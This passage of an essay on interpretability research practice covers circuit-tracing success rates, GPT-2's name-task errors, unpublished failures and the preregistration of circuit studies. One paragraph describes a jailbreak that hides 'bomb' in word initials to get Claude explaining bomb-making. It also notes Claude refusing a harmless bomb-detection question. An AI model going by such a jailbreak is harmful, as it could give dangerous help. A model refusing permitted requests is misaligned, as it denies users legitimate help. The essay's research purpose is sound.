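That leaves about 196 of 926 failures, or 21%. The team sorted these by whether the influence of the prompt's words explained the mistake, only the graph of internal states did, or neither gave a clue. Outside mathematics, the influence of the prompt's words explained most of the mistakes. For example, a model that used a comma after the user had banned commas had given too little weight to the word "commas". In mathematics, a substantial share of the mistakes remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues think explaining those would require tracing individual neurons.

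Even if the method had explained all 196 cases, it would have explained only about a fifth of the failures, though someone who saw only those cases would think it usually works. The team deliberately set strict requirements, and looser ones would have let in more cases. The counts still suggest that the first problem on Anthropic's list, the lack of a single decisive token, is common in realistic tasks.

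These figures don't show whether circuit tracing has improved since March 2025, because they come from different models, methods and prompts, and each team defined success differently.

### Nine million prompts

Researchers can sometimes test every possible prompt instead of a sample. IOI prompts come from templates with fixed lists of names, places and objects, so their number is finite. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* tested GPT-2 small on all of the about nine million prompts that fit the templates in which the repeated name comes first, such as "John and Mary... John".

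The model scored the wrong name higher on 1.348% of the prompts, or about 125,000. Wang and colleagues had found an error rate of 0.7% on 100,000 random prompts, but their prompts used both word orders, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

The errors were not evenly spread. GPT-2 small did especially badly when the repeated name was Lisa, and worst of all when the right answer was one of these five names:

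| Right answer | Average logit difference | Standard deviation | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katie | 0.02 | 1.19 | 49% |
| Alicia | 0.20 | 1.07 | 43% |
| Michelle | 0.21 | 0.94 | 41% |
| Samantha | 0.23 | 1.11 | 42% |
| Lindsay | 0.28 | 0.94 | 38% |

The last column assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed. When Lisa was paired with any other name, the difference averaged about 1.8. The larger GPT-2 models had far lower error rates, 0.044% for medium and 0.064% for large, and the researcher found no obvious pattern in their errors.

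A random sample of 100 prompts would contain one or two errors and give no hint that Lisa was involved. A sample can estimate an overall rate but easily miss a small group of prompts on which the model nearly always struggles. The standard account of IOI doesn't predict this group either, because a model that eliminates the repeated name and outputs the other should handle Lisa and Katie as well as any other pair.

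These are the model's errors. Counting all the circuit's failures would require running the circuit on all nine million prompts too. That is possible for a small model and a task built from templates, but ordinary text has no complete list of prompts to run.

Researchers can check the label on a single component in the same way. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers studying IOI had called a "previous-token" head. On 150 passages of more varied text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, but found none. Both labels might have seemed right to someone who had seen only one or two well-chosen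 prompts.

### What a full record would contain

The obvious remedy is to report every prompt tried. A team would log each prompt before drawing its graph, so that nobody could quietly drop it later. The completed entry would include the prompt's source, the model and settings, the graph, the proposed explanation, the results of any interventions, and the grade with the reason for it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends similar records for tests of AI agents, with the grader's input, rubric and decision kept alongside the agent's work.

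A log of hand-picked prompts would still be weak evidence about other prompts. To estimate a general success rate, the team would also need to draw prompts at random from a named source and count them separately. If the true rate is near 25%, the team would need about 72 random prompts to estimate it to within 10 percentage points and about 288 to estimate it to within 5.

The team would also have to define insight in advance. For example, a graph might pass only if the grader can name an intermediate step and correctly predict how suppressing that step's features will change the output. The Dallas graph would pass this test, and the original Aunt Sally graph would fail.

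Finally, the team would publish a random selection of the failed graphs. Readers could then judge whether the grading was too harsh, and someone might explain a graph that the team couldn't. Ameisen and colleagues published useful examples of failures, but they chose them to illustrate particular problems, so the examples don't show what a typical failure looks like.

### Objections to counting

Prompts are hard to count during exploration. If a researcher types a sentence, changes a word, fixes a typo and tries again, it isn't clear whether that makes one prompt or four. Having to justify each attempt might also discourage people from trying odd ideas. Lindsey and colleagues think the best test of a method, as with a microscope, is what it discovers. They are right about exploration, and showing that a mechanism exists doesn't require a success rate. But anyone who relies on the method,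 for instance to check a model for hidden goals, needs to know how often it misses things. A team can explore freely, then run the finished method on a fresh random sample and count only those prompts.

Grading is harder. Patel and colleagues could use a clear rule because the middle step between Dallas and Austin is known to be Texas. For most prompts, nobody knows the right answer beforehand, and a rule based on an expected step would miss surprises. When Anthropic's researchers studied the rhyming poem, for example, they expected Claude to improvise the last word but found planning instead. A looser rule would allow for such surprises, but it would also make wishful thinking easier. Two people could grade each graph separately, much as two of the researchers on *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* independently checked its findings. Reporting how often the graders agreed would show readers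 how subjective the grades were.

Lindsey and colleagues say the overall picture in a graph usually becomes clear within one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. At that speed, one person would need roughly two to four weeks to study 72 graphs. A company could spare someone for that long, but it is a lot to ask of a student. A smaller sample would still help. Five successes in 20 random prompts would give an interval of 11% to 47% for the success rate, which is wide but enough to rule out that the method works most of the time.

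### Do automated logs make this cheap?

Software has already made part of the work very cheap. Patel and colleagues' program annotates a graph with 40 to 80 features for about 5 cents and one with nearly 600 for about 60 cents, so annotating 72 graphs would cost between $4 and $43. Because the program works from written descriptions of features, it can also process graphs made of neurons. The team ran it on the same 100 capitals questions using neuron graphs from *ADAG* (2026), another automated system for describing attribution graphs. A shared list of prompts lets researchers compare two methods without picking the best examples for each.

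The program's groups scored as well as human-made ones on tests of whether a group's description fits its members. But a group can have an accurate description and still not explain the output. On arithmetic questions, the program's labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes the same gap in the wider field, where software increasingly finds the circuits but people still do most of the explaining.

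AI agents are also starting to take over the work of explaining circuits, and they can keep a record as they go. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits. It proposed a role for each component, designed experiments to test that hypothesis and revised it. Across the study, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component analysis. Human researchers could rarely say how many experiments they had run to arrive at each label in a circuit diagram.

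The agent's explanations matched the published ones fairly well, but so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments. Evidence also suggested that Claude had memorised the published findings for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues. Even a complete log of an agent's experiments therefore may not show that its answer depended on any of them.

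*Pando* (2026) describes an agent that searched for better interpretability methods instead of explaining a circuit. It produced 78 variants in about 25.5 hours. The agent found that the same code could score 83.5% on one run and 77.3% on the next, because the language model involved varied in its answers. With that much noise, the best of 78 scores probably overstates how good the method is. The agent ran a separate set of test cases only twice and did not use the results to guide its choices. Reporting these details lets readers judge the final score much better than they could from the winning variant alone.

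Automated logging makes it easy to keep a complete record, but checking that record can still take a lot of work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* warns that building an accurate picture from logs is not trivial. *Atlas* (2026), which presents a tool for reviewing long agent runs, found that researchers had trouble working out which of an agent's decisions had mattered and whether the run had served their goal. In a test with 14 researchers, the tool made the decisions clearer and the review less taxing.

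It also covers only the runs that a researcher chooses to release. Someone who starts ten agents and publishes the complete log of one has reported every prompt from that run but hidden the other nine runs.

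## Why failures go unpublished and where they can appear

Whole projects can go missing in the same way as prompts and agent runs. Researchers use the term "file drawer" for results left unpublished because they were negative, after a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal. A file drawer makes circuit methods look more successful than they are if many searches fail, researchers write up failures less often than successes, and readers judge the field by what researchers write up.

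Some invented numbers show how large the distortion could be. Suppose researchers run 100 searches and 30 succeed. They publish 90% of the successes, which is 27, and 10% of the 70 failures, which is seven. Readers see 34 results, of which 79% are successes, although the true rate was 30%. More generally, let s be the true success rate, a the chance that researchers publish a success, and b the chance that they publish a failure. The share of successes in the published record is

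sa / [sa + (1 − s)b]

Only the ratio of a to b matters. If researchers published half as much of everything, the record would still show 79%. Publishing more of the failures brings the figure down quickly at first:

| Share of failures published | Failures in the record | Successes as a share of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 79% |
| One third | 23 | 54% |
| 50% | 35 | 44% |
| 90% | 63 | 30% |

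### How well the premises hold up

Many circuit searches probably fail, but nobody has counted the failures or keeps a list of the searches people start. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave insight on about a quarter of prompts, but that estimate comes from a single project, which produced a long paper full of successes.

Direct evidence that researchers leave out failures is thin too, because an unreported failure leaves little trace. The clearest case comes from Nanda and colleagues, who were unusually open about failing to explain factual recall. Their *Fact Finding* posts mention a toy model that mapped pairs of integers to arbitrary labels. The team knew all of its training data and could generate more at will, yet found it no easier to interpret than Pythia. They referred readers to the fourth post for this work, but it isn't there. When a reader asked whether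 part of the post was missing, the team explained privately that they had left out several toy experiments because the results were uniformly negative. The reader added this explanation to the comment in January 2024. Another reader also couldn't find the toy model and asked about it.

Five posts were already a lot to read, so leaving out some side experiments was understandable. But in the same comment, the first reader's best guess for how to study the problem further was to look at more toy models of memorisation. The reader knew how the team's attempts had turned out, but not how large the networks were or what the team had done to interpret them. More than a year later, BorisTheBrave did a similar experiment with a small network for memorising random facts. A write-up of the team's side experiments might have saved him some work, or at least given him something to compare his results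 with.

That single case concerns side experiments rather than a whole project. Some other fields have actual rates because someone had a list of the studies. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a 2014 paper by Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits on social science experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results from those experiments. If at most a third of failed circuit searches were published and the other invented numbers stayed the same, successes would make up at least 54% of the record.

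There are good reasons not to apply that rate to circuit searches. A funded experiment has a plan, a budget and a test that can produce a null result. A circuit search may be one person's weekend project, which they can easily forget, so the share of failures that researchers write up could be even lower. It could also be higher, because anyone can describe a failed search on a forum in an afternoon, without reviewers. And a circuit search often has no single test to fail. If someone adjusts the settings until a circuit passes, they report the failure as a success instead of leaving it unpublished.

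Something similar seems to happen in research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Lee cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles on the subject. In 93% of them, the researchers said machine learning beat conventional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning loses. The weak baselines suggest that some of the reported wins were actually losses.

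Judging circuit research by its publications doesn't always make readers too optimistic. Tan, for example, was disappointed. Google DeepMind's disappointing results with SAEs were among the most widely discussed findings of 2025. People who follow the field closely have seen many negative results, but regulators or hospital staff who have read about only a few published circuits may not have.

Most of the published negative results are about methods. A finding that a popular tool is unreliable interests everyone who uses it, but few people care that somebody looked for one circuit in one model and didn't find it. The published record may therefore be fairly balanced about SAEs or faithfulness scores while greatly overstating how often a search for a given behaviour ends in a readable circuit. Publication venues' rules encourage this imbalance.

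### Negative results at the large conferences

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted 24.52% of main-track papers (5,290 of 21,575), according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

The following year, NeurIPS (2026) made a change that could help people with failures to report. It asked authors in the main track to choose one of five contribution types, including Negative Results. Its two examples of that type are well-known papers, one from 2017 proving that several reasonable definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once, and one from 2016 arguing that the usual explanations for why models work on new data don't apply to neural networks.

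The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines set a high bar for this category:

- **Quality:** it isn't enough that an experiment failed to turn out as hoped. The paper has to ground the result in deeper analysis, such as a proof or careful follow-up experiments.
- **Significance:** the result should change how researchers approach an important question. A failure to achieve something that few people want doesn't count.
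- **Originality:** the result has to be surprising, which means that it contradicts something widely believed.

A paper doesn't have to offer a solution to qualify, but few failed circuit searches would. Stander and colleagues' challenge to the matrix account of group operations probably would have, because it contradicted a published explanation and supplied an alternative. Tan's search for refusal circuits would not, because it didn't contradict an accepted view or offer a tested explanation.

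Failed attempts to explain a component are especially hard to publish under these guidelines, which call for an analysis of the failure. Researchers who can't work out what part of a network does often can't say why they failed either.

The demand for surprise also makes it impossible to estimate a failure rate by counting papers. The first convincing failure of a popular method is surprising, but by the tenth, everyone expects the method to fail, so the result no longer counts as original under the guidelines, even though it is just as true.

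NeurIPS rejects three in four papers, so it makes sense for it to choose the most interesting failures, but this does little to correct the ratio of failures to successes in the published record. The category also carries a risk for authors because they can't switch to another contribution type after submitting. If reviewers find the result sound but unsurprising, the paper must still meet the category's higher bar.

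### What reviewers did for the IOI paper

Peer review can also make researchers say more about the failures in a successful paper. Reviewers of the IOI paper that Wang and colleagues submitted to a conference complained that its discussion of limitations was too thin and that it overstated some claims. The programme chairs asked the team for a stronger, more critical discussion of the limitations, and to justify the paper's claims or tone them down.

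A researcher who had helped the team answer its reviewers later singled out one of them for praise. This reviewer had noticed a mistake in how the team defined the task, and had questioned the use of an average logit difference instead of an average absolute difference. If a circuit scores too high on one prompt and too low on the next, the errors cancel in an ordinary average, but an average of absolute differences counts both. Miller and colleagues documented the problem in 2024, but the reviewer had spotted it before the team's paper was published. This was one reason the researcher came to think better of academic peer review.

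Another interpretability researcher rated the paper among their favourites of 2022 but found it hard to read, and guessed that the effort to conform to peer review had made it worse. Reviewers also approved both of the conflicting papers on group operations. They can only improve papers that are submitted, and people rarely submit one about a search that found nothing.

### Failing to reproduce someone else's result

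Researchers can publish a failure to reproduce someone else's positive result more easily than a failure of their own project. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) began in 2018 by inviting researchers to pick a paper, try to reproduce it and report what happened. In 2026 it became an official track at NeurIPS. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) states that negative results and partial failures to reproduce are as valuable as confirmations if researchers clearly explain what they tried and found. It also acknowledges that the field's usual standard of novelty doesn't reward such work.

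The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) tries to make reproducibility studies more prestigious. Each paper must first pass review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that accepts submissions all year. The MLRC committee then checks only that the paper suits the track. A student who shows that a published result doesn't hold up can get a journal article and a presentation at a leading conference.

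MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, at least four of which re-examine interpretability research. Two teams separately reproduced the same work on bilinear MLPs, a simplified kind of layer meant to be readable directly from its weights, and one of their papers won an award. The other two papers are about CLIP, a model that matches images with text. None of the 16 titles mentions a search for a circuit in a language model.

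The rules partly explain this. The NeurIPS call requires submissions to concern papers that appeared at leading machine learning conferences or in journals from 2025 onwards. A new attempt to reproduce the 2022 IOI circuit would not qualify because the original work is too old. Attempts to reproduce *Fact Finding* or Anthropic's attribution graphs would not qualify either, because both were published on websites.

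BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, is more flexible. Its 2026 *Call for Papers* announced a special track for papers of up to six pages that reproduce established interpretability results and add better statistics, random baselines or tests on new models. The organisers say that such incremental work is usually hard to publish. They also ran a reproducibility challenge that welcomed negative results in every track. In describing the challenge, they cite studies showing that interpretability methods can give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, and say that work of this kind often lacks a suitable venue because its scope is narrow.

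Venues for replication studies don't help a team whose own search failed, since it has no published claim to reproduce. Suppose one team publishes a circuit and another can't find it. The second team can send its result to several places. If neither team had found the circuit, neither would have an obvious place to publish, although the evidence that the circuit doesn't exist would be stronger.

### Workshops for work in progress

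Specialist workshops are a better fit for an original search that found nothing. In 2024, the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited "rigorous negative results", along with other less standard contributions such as software and tutorials. But its criteria were originality and novelty, technical strength and relevance, and a failed search with ordinary methods isn't very original. Criticism of the field's methods could do well. One of the three cash prizes went to *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, and an honourable mention went to a paper on the problems that counterfactuals pose for interpreting networks.

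Later calls were broader. The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) promised to take "an expansive view" of what furthers the field. That event had an audience of more than 600, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. The workshop's announcement *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* welcomed work at any stage.

The 2024 and 2026 workshops were non-archival, meaning that they didn't formally publish the papers they accepted. This helps researchers with promising projects, who can get comments and still submit the work to a conference. But a failed search that no conference will accept stays formally unpublished, even if a workshop accepts it.

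The best place to publish an ordinary failure was a small track at ACL's *1st Workshop on the Interplay of Model Behavior and Model Internals* in 2025. It invited papers of up to four pages on lessons from "negative or inconclusive experiments". Including inconclusive experiments matters because most dropped circuit projects don't end with a clear negative result, and a researcher who has to present one may be tempted to claim more than the search supports.

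The workshop series I Can't Believe It's Not Better also covers failures, but it isn't always open to circuit research. Its 2026 edition is about the failures of AI in biology, according to the workshop list from NeurIPS (2026). The list also includes Interpretability as a Science, a workshop on rigorous foundations for understanding language models, which may suit some failed searches better.

### Laboratory updates and forums

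A laboratory with its own website can publish without a journal or conference. Anthropic's interpretability team posts short notes about work in progress, and its *Circuits Updates* for April 2025 include points the team thought it would probably never write a paper about. The team asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

One note describes a prompt that the researchers studied for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* but left out. The paper describes a trick that hides the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and gets Claude to start explaining how to make one. The omitted prompt spelled the word with spaces between the letters, and Claude refused. The researchers expected this refusal to resemble Claude's refusal of a direct request, but they couldn't explain it. They found no features in the graph that seemed specific to making a bomb, and when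 they traced the early features for harmful requests backwards, they mostly reached error nodes.

The researchers still learned something from the graph. It gave little weight to the word "make", so they expected that changing it to "detect" would have no effect. Claude did refuse the harmless version too, and its reply implied that the user had asked how to create a bomb. It also refused a simple question about detecting a bomb when the letters were spaced out. The researchers had chosen the prompt as a halfway case between the trick and the direct request, and had not expected the spacing to make Claude more likely to refuse. Without the update, outsiders would not have learned about the discovery or the failure to explain it.

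In the same update, the team tried to interpret the ten features that were active on the most text and had plausible ideas about six. A team risks little by admitting in an informal note that it had no explanation for the other four. But the laboratory's staff decide what to include, no outside reviewer checks the notes, and readers can't tell how many other prompts the team left out.

Everyone else can use a forum or a blog. *Fact Finding*, Tan's account of leaving the field and BorisTheBrave's list of failed projects were all published this way. A post doesn't have to be novel, and readers can question the author directly, which is how the omitted toy experiments became known. LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, also runs a yearly review of older posts, so readers can reassess a failure once they know whether anyone built on it.

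But posts are easy to overlook. The explanation for the missing toy experiments appears only in an edit to a reader's comment. Lan and colleagues see this as a general problem in interpretability. Replications, corrections and small negative results are scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers are unlikely to find them, and they are lost if the server or thread disappears.

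### Proposals for a shared record

Some researchers want existing venues to publish more failures. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl et al., 2024) argues for this across machine learning, and Lan and colleagues cite it on the value of results that steer others away from an approach. The new category at NeurIPS helps, but only a little for unsurprising failures.

Lan and colleagues go further and propose a website where interpretability researchers could post any result, however small. They could upload code and data from a failed replication or an unfinished search, and other people could comment at any time or continue the work. Each important claim would have a page collecting the evidence for and against it. If someone refuted an assumption behind a claim, the site would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. Checks that repeatedly proved useful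 would become guidelines, which the community could keep revising.

The site would also try to give researchers credit by recording who contributed each replication, correction or dead end. Researchers could show this record to employers, as programmers do with their work on GitHub, but it would help only if employers cared about it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform depends on active users and doesn't have them yet. LessWrong already has users, and it isn't clear that they would move to another site because it was better organized.

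Two smaller efforts depend less on a new community. Lan and colleagues describe ARBOR, a project from David Bau's laboratory in which people post questions about reasoning models, look for collaborators and share partial results on a page for each experiment. ARBOR could record a failure while the work is still going on, before anyone has to decide whether it deserves a write-up. The other effort, Second Look Research, aims to replicate interpretability and safety research and release the code. Like the reproducibility tracks, it starts from published claims.

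Lee argues that large language models have made all such records more valuable. Leaving failures unpublished once made sense, Lee says, because researchers had limited time to read and finding someone else's failure often took longer than repeating it. A language model can search a huge number of reports in seconds, so a researcher could learn about a dead end before spending months on it. Lee adds that models trained mainly on published successes may overrate an experiment's chances, and may make poor reviewers because they have seen so few failures. Lee proposes testing this by asking models to predict the results of several hundred completed clinical trials, with and without information about related failures, but hasn't run the experiment.

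The argument about effort is incomplete, because AI also makes it easier to repeat a failed experiment. An automated search of a small model can take minutes, and AI agents can run many of the follow-up experiments. If a new attempt takes an hour and needs little supervision, it may be more useful than an old report that omits half the settings. The argument is much stronger for failures that took people months, such as the factual recall project.

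### Objections to publishing more failures

Lee divides failures into flawed experiments, sound experiments with a negative outcome, and cases where nobody can tell which of these happened. Most failed circuit searches, including Tan's, fall into the third group, so they are weak evidence. Lee warns that many careless failure reports might be worse than the current lack of reports.

A positive control like bigsnarfdude's would make such reports more useful. A site could require every contributor to include one, along with the settings and the reason for stopping, without asking anyone to judge whether the failure was important.

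Finding people to review negative results would be difficult, since reviewers are already scarce. NeurIPS invited 1,021 people to review proposals for its 2026 workshops and recruited 353. Lee reports that submissions to ICLR, another large conference, rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026, and that a company that detects AI-written text flagged 21% of the 2026 reviews as entirely machine-written. A failed search can also take longer to review than a successful one, because the reviewer has to work out whether the researchers would have found a circuit if there had been one, instead of checking a circuit shown in the paper.

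Researchers also have little incentive to publish failures. Writing one up takes time they could spend on the next project, and it may save competitors the months that the author lost. Lee concedes that little will change, however good the websites are, unless hiring and promotion committees give credit for such work.

Researchers could avoid most of these difficulties by routinely using a paper's appendix to list the behaviours they gave up on and the toy models they learned nothing from, with a few lines on what they tried. The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop allowed appendices of any length and told reviewers they didn't have to read them, and BlackboxNLP sets no limit on appendices either. Researchers would already be getting credit for the paper, and nobody would have to review the list. Nanda and colleagues could have added such a list to the end of their fourth post. For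 a project that never produced a paper, a four-page track open to inconclusive experiments is still the closest fit.

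## Preregistering a circuit study

Researchers who preregister a study commit to a plan by recording their hypotheses, methods and rules for judging the results before they see any results. They usually do this on a website that adds a time stamp, such as the Open Science Framework. They can still change the plan if they report what they changed and why. Workshops, forums and appendices, by contrast, rely on researchers to write up a failure after it has happened, when they have little reason to do so.

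For a registered report, a journal reviews the question, methods and analysis plan before the research starts. If it accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan and interpret the results fairly (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022, *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*). Preregistering a plan without this review doesn't oblige anyone to publish. More than 300 journals now offer registered reports, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

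Machine learning researchers have rarely tried either practice. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the main archive of papers on natural language processing (NLP) and found four that mentioned preregistration. NeurIPS hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe them as small, with few submissions, and report that AI venues don't require preregistration.

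### Exploring and confirming

Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis that the researchers stated in advance. Exploratory research looks for hypotheses and doesn't need to be preregistered. Problems arise when researchers find a pattern in some data and then present the same data as a test of it.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) applies this distinction to circuits. In exploratory patching, researchers usually patch components one at a time to find a circuit. In confirmatory patching, they patch many at once to check that the circuit includes everything needed for the task. But if they use the same prompts for both and adjust the circuit whenever the check fails, the check becomes part of the exploration. Confirmation requires prompts that weren't used to build the circuit and a standard fixed beforehand.

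### Results from psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Chambers and Tzavella think less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the gap. They mention two other possible causes. Researchers who know a journal will publish their results whatever they find may test riskier hypotheses, which are more often wrong. The format may also attract people who would report their results carefully anyway.

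An older comparison eases the first of these worries. From 1976 to 1992, a parapsychology journal published an early form of registered report alongside ordinary papers. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman and colleagues (2019) found that 8.4% of 131 tests in the registered reports were statistically significant, compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in the ordinary papers. If psychic powers don't exist and the researchers used the usual 5% cut-off, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance, however risky the hypothesis. The rate in the registered reports was close to this and far below the rate in the ordinary papers. Researchers who submitted registered reports may have been more careful, which could still account for some of the difference.

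Both comparisons concern registered reports. The evidence on preregistration without a promise to publish is mixed, and a team can still register a plan, fail and not report it. Reviewers also seldom check the plans. In one survey cited in *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. *RegCheck* also cites research from several fields showing that authors often depart from their plans without disclosing it. The paper's software, also called RegCheck, helps people compare a plan with the finished paper.

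### A plan for one circuit search

Suppose a team wants to know how GPT-2 small chooses between "is" and "was" when an earlier phrase determines the tense. This study would be much narrower than Greenblatt's unpublished search, which covered the same two words in ordinary web text. The team could register the following plan, in which the numbers are examples.

| Entry | Commitment | When the team can fix it |
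|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model prefers "was" after "Last year the shop" and "is" after "Right now the shop" | Before exploring |
| Premise | The full model prefers the right word on at least 90% of the exploration prompts | Before exploring |
| Held-out prompts | 400 prompts from 20 templates, with no templates, nouns or time phrases in common with the exploration prompts | Before exploring |
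| Metric | The right word's score minus the wrong word's, and how often the circuit and the model prefer the same word | Before exploring |
| Ablation | Replace every head and MLP outside the circuit with its average over 500 exploration prompts, half past and half present | Before exploring |
| Size limit | 30 of the model's 156 heads and MLPs | Before exploring |
| Threshold | 80–120% of the model's average score difference, and the same word on at least 90% of prompts | Before exploring, if the team knows what is realistic |
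| Random baseline | The circuit agrees with the model more often than at least 990 of 999 random circuits with as many heads and MLPs in each layer | The rule before exploring, the random circuits after |
| Positive control | The same search finds an acceptable circuit for IOI | Before exploring |
| Stopping rule | Four weeks or 20 candidate circuits, whichever comes first | Before exploring |
| If the search fails | Post the plan, the log and the best candidate within two months | Before exploring |
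| The circuit | A list of its components and connections | After exploring |
| Roles | What each component does, with a prediction about a new intervention | After exploring |
| History | How many candidates and settings the team tried | After exploring |

The team would therefore register twice, once before exploring and once just before opening the held-out prompts. It can't list the circuit's components in the first plan because the search is meant to find them. If it doesn't know what score is realistic, it can leave the threshold until the second plan, but it should then disclose its best candidate's score so far.

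Several entries are meant to prevent problems found in earlier circuit studies. The threshold has an upper limit because a circuit can score higher than the full model. The plan counts how often the circuit's answer matches the model's because errors can cancel out in an average. The replacement averages come from equal numbers of past-tense and present-tense prompts so that they don't favour either tense.

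If the team's circuit were no better than a random one, it would pass the baseline test about 1% of the time. If the model and circuit agree on about 90% of prompts, 400 independent prompts would be enough to estimate the agreement rate to within about three percentage points. Prompts from the same template aren't independent, so the true margin is wider.

Keeping sets of prompts strictly separate is practical. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how a language model learns to handle repeated names, ranked attention heads on one set of prompts and then froze the selection. It measured the heads' effect using prompts that shared no names or templates with those used to calculate the replacement averages.

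For the roles, the team might predict that copying a particular head's output from a past prompt will make "was" the more likely completion on at least 80% of the held-out present prompts. The circuit could fail this test even if it passed all the others.

The plan should also give the conclusion that the team will draw from each possible result. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) used this approach, with a claim written in advance for every outcome, including failure. The tense search could use these:

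| Result | What the team will report |
|---|---|
| The premise fails | GPT-2 small doesn't reliably make this choice, so there is no behaviour to explain |
| The positive control fails | The method didn't work on a known case, so the search is no evidence about tense |
| No candidate passes on the exploration prompts | This search found no circuit of 30 or fewer heads and MLPs under these settings |
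| A candidate passes there but misses the threshold on the held-out prompts | The circuit depends on the wording of the exploration prompts |
| The circuit meets the threshold but doesn't beat the random circuits | A null result, since choosing these components had no detectable benefit |
| The circuit passes but the predictions about roles fail | The components matter, but the team can't explain what they do |

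A preregistered plan can easily leave out a possible result. The plan for *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of language models that invent references, had rules for a rise of at least five percentage points and for a change of less than five in either direction. It had no rule for a fall of five points or more, which the researchers later recognised as the most likely result.

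### Preregistered circuit studies so far

At least two circuit studies have been preregistered, both in 2026. In one, a multiverse analysis of IOI, Mahale fixed the thresholds before the main run and predicted that the circuits would disagree about as often as random ones. They didn't, and Mahale reported the prediction as rejected.

The other is a replication by Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* When patching one head changes the logit difference by 0.5, researchers often assume that the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head changed, but patching one head at a time generally can't test this. Kadu and colleagues tested it on the IOI circuit by changing an S-Inhibition head and measuring the effect of a Name Mover, with the Name Mover's own output held fixed or replaced. In the median run, the effect changed by only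 2.62% of its typical size.

They had not planned the original analysis in advance, so they preregistered a replication on 24 new prompts. The result met both of their size criteria in all eight templates. They still call the finding exploratory, partly because a comparison with control heads was unresolved.

Both studies re-examined a known circuit, so there is no direct evidence yet on whether preregistration would lead researchers to report more failed searches for new circuits. Those searches are the projects most likely to go unreported if they fail.

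Related work on the internals of language models gives some reason for optimism. *Not One Belief* (2026), which studied how models' confidence changes when a user tries to mislead them, reported that both of its preregistered hypotheses failed and labelled almost everything else exploratory. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), about rules that models learn and then lose during training, includes a ledger of predictions that passed, failed or couldn't be scored. For *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the researchers put their plans in a public repository and dated each amendment. In one plan, they named the null result as the more publishable outcome.

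### Is circuit research too exploratory?

Researchers often don't know what they are looking for. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who wrote that their most important hypotheses "could never have been formulated ahead of time." The same is true of some circuit findings, such as the Backup Name Movers, which Wang and colleagues discovered by accident.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents this objection and several others as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One points to a study of how a multilingual model transfers what it learns between languages, and argues that the researchers could hardly have known beforehand which differences between languages would matter. The other replies that exploratory work needn't be registered, and that researchers can update their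 plans.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend following up a discovery with a preregistered test on new data. A sceptic in their paper's dialogue points out that most NLP papers reuse old datasets, so researchers may already have looked at the data before they register. This is less of a problem for circuit studies, because a team can generate hundreds of prompts from new templates in minutes.

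A test on new prompts still uses the same model, though, and researchers already know a great deal about GPT-2 small. *Natural Ungrokking* set aside three unevaluated training runs for later preregistered tests. A circuit team could do the same with small models it trains itself. It would have to decide in advance whether it was predicting the same heads or only the same algorithm, since the heads can differ between runs.

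### Plans written after a secret trial

Horton and colleagues, who use language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments, doubt that preregistration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. A researcher can run it, see the result and then register a plan that is certain to succeed. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because researchers who can afford to try every version of an experiment need a plan to restrain them.

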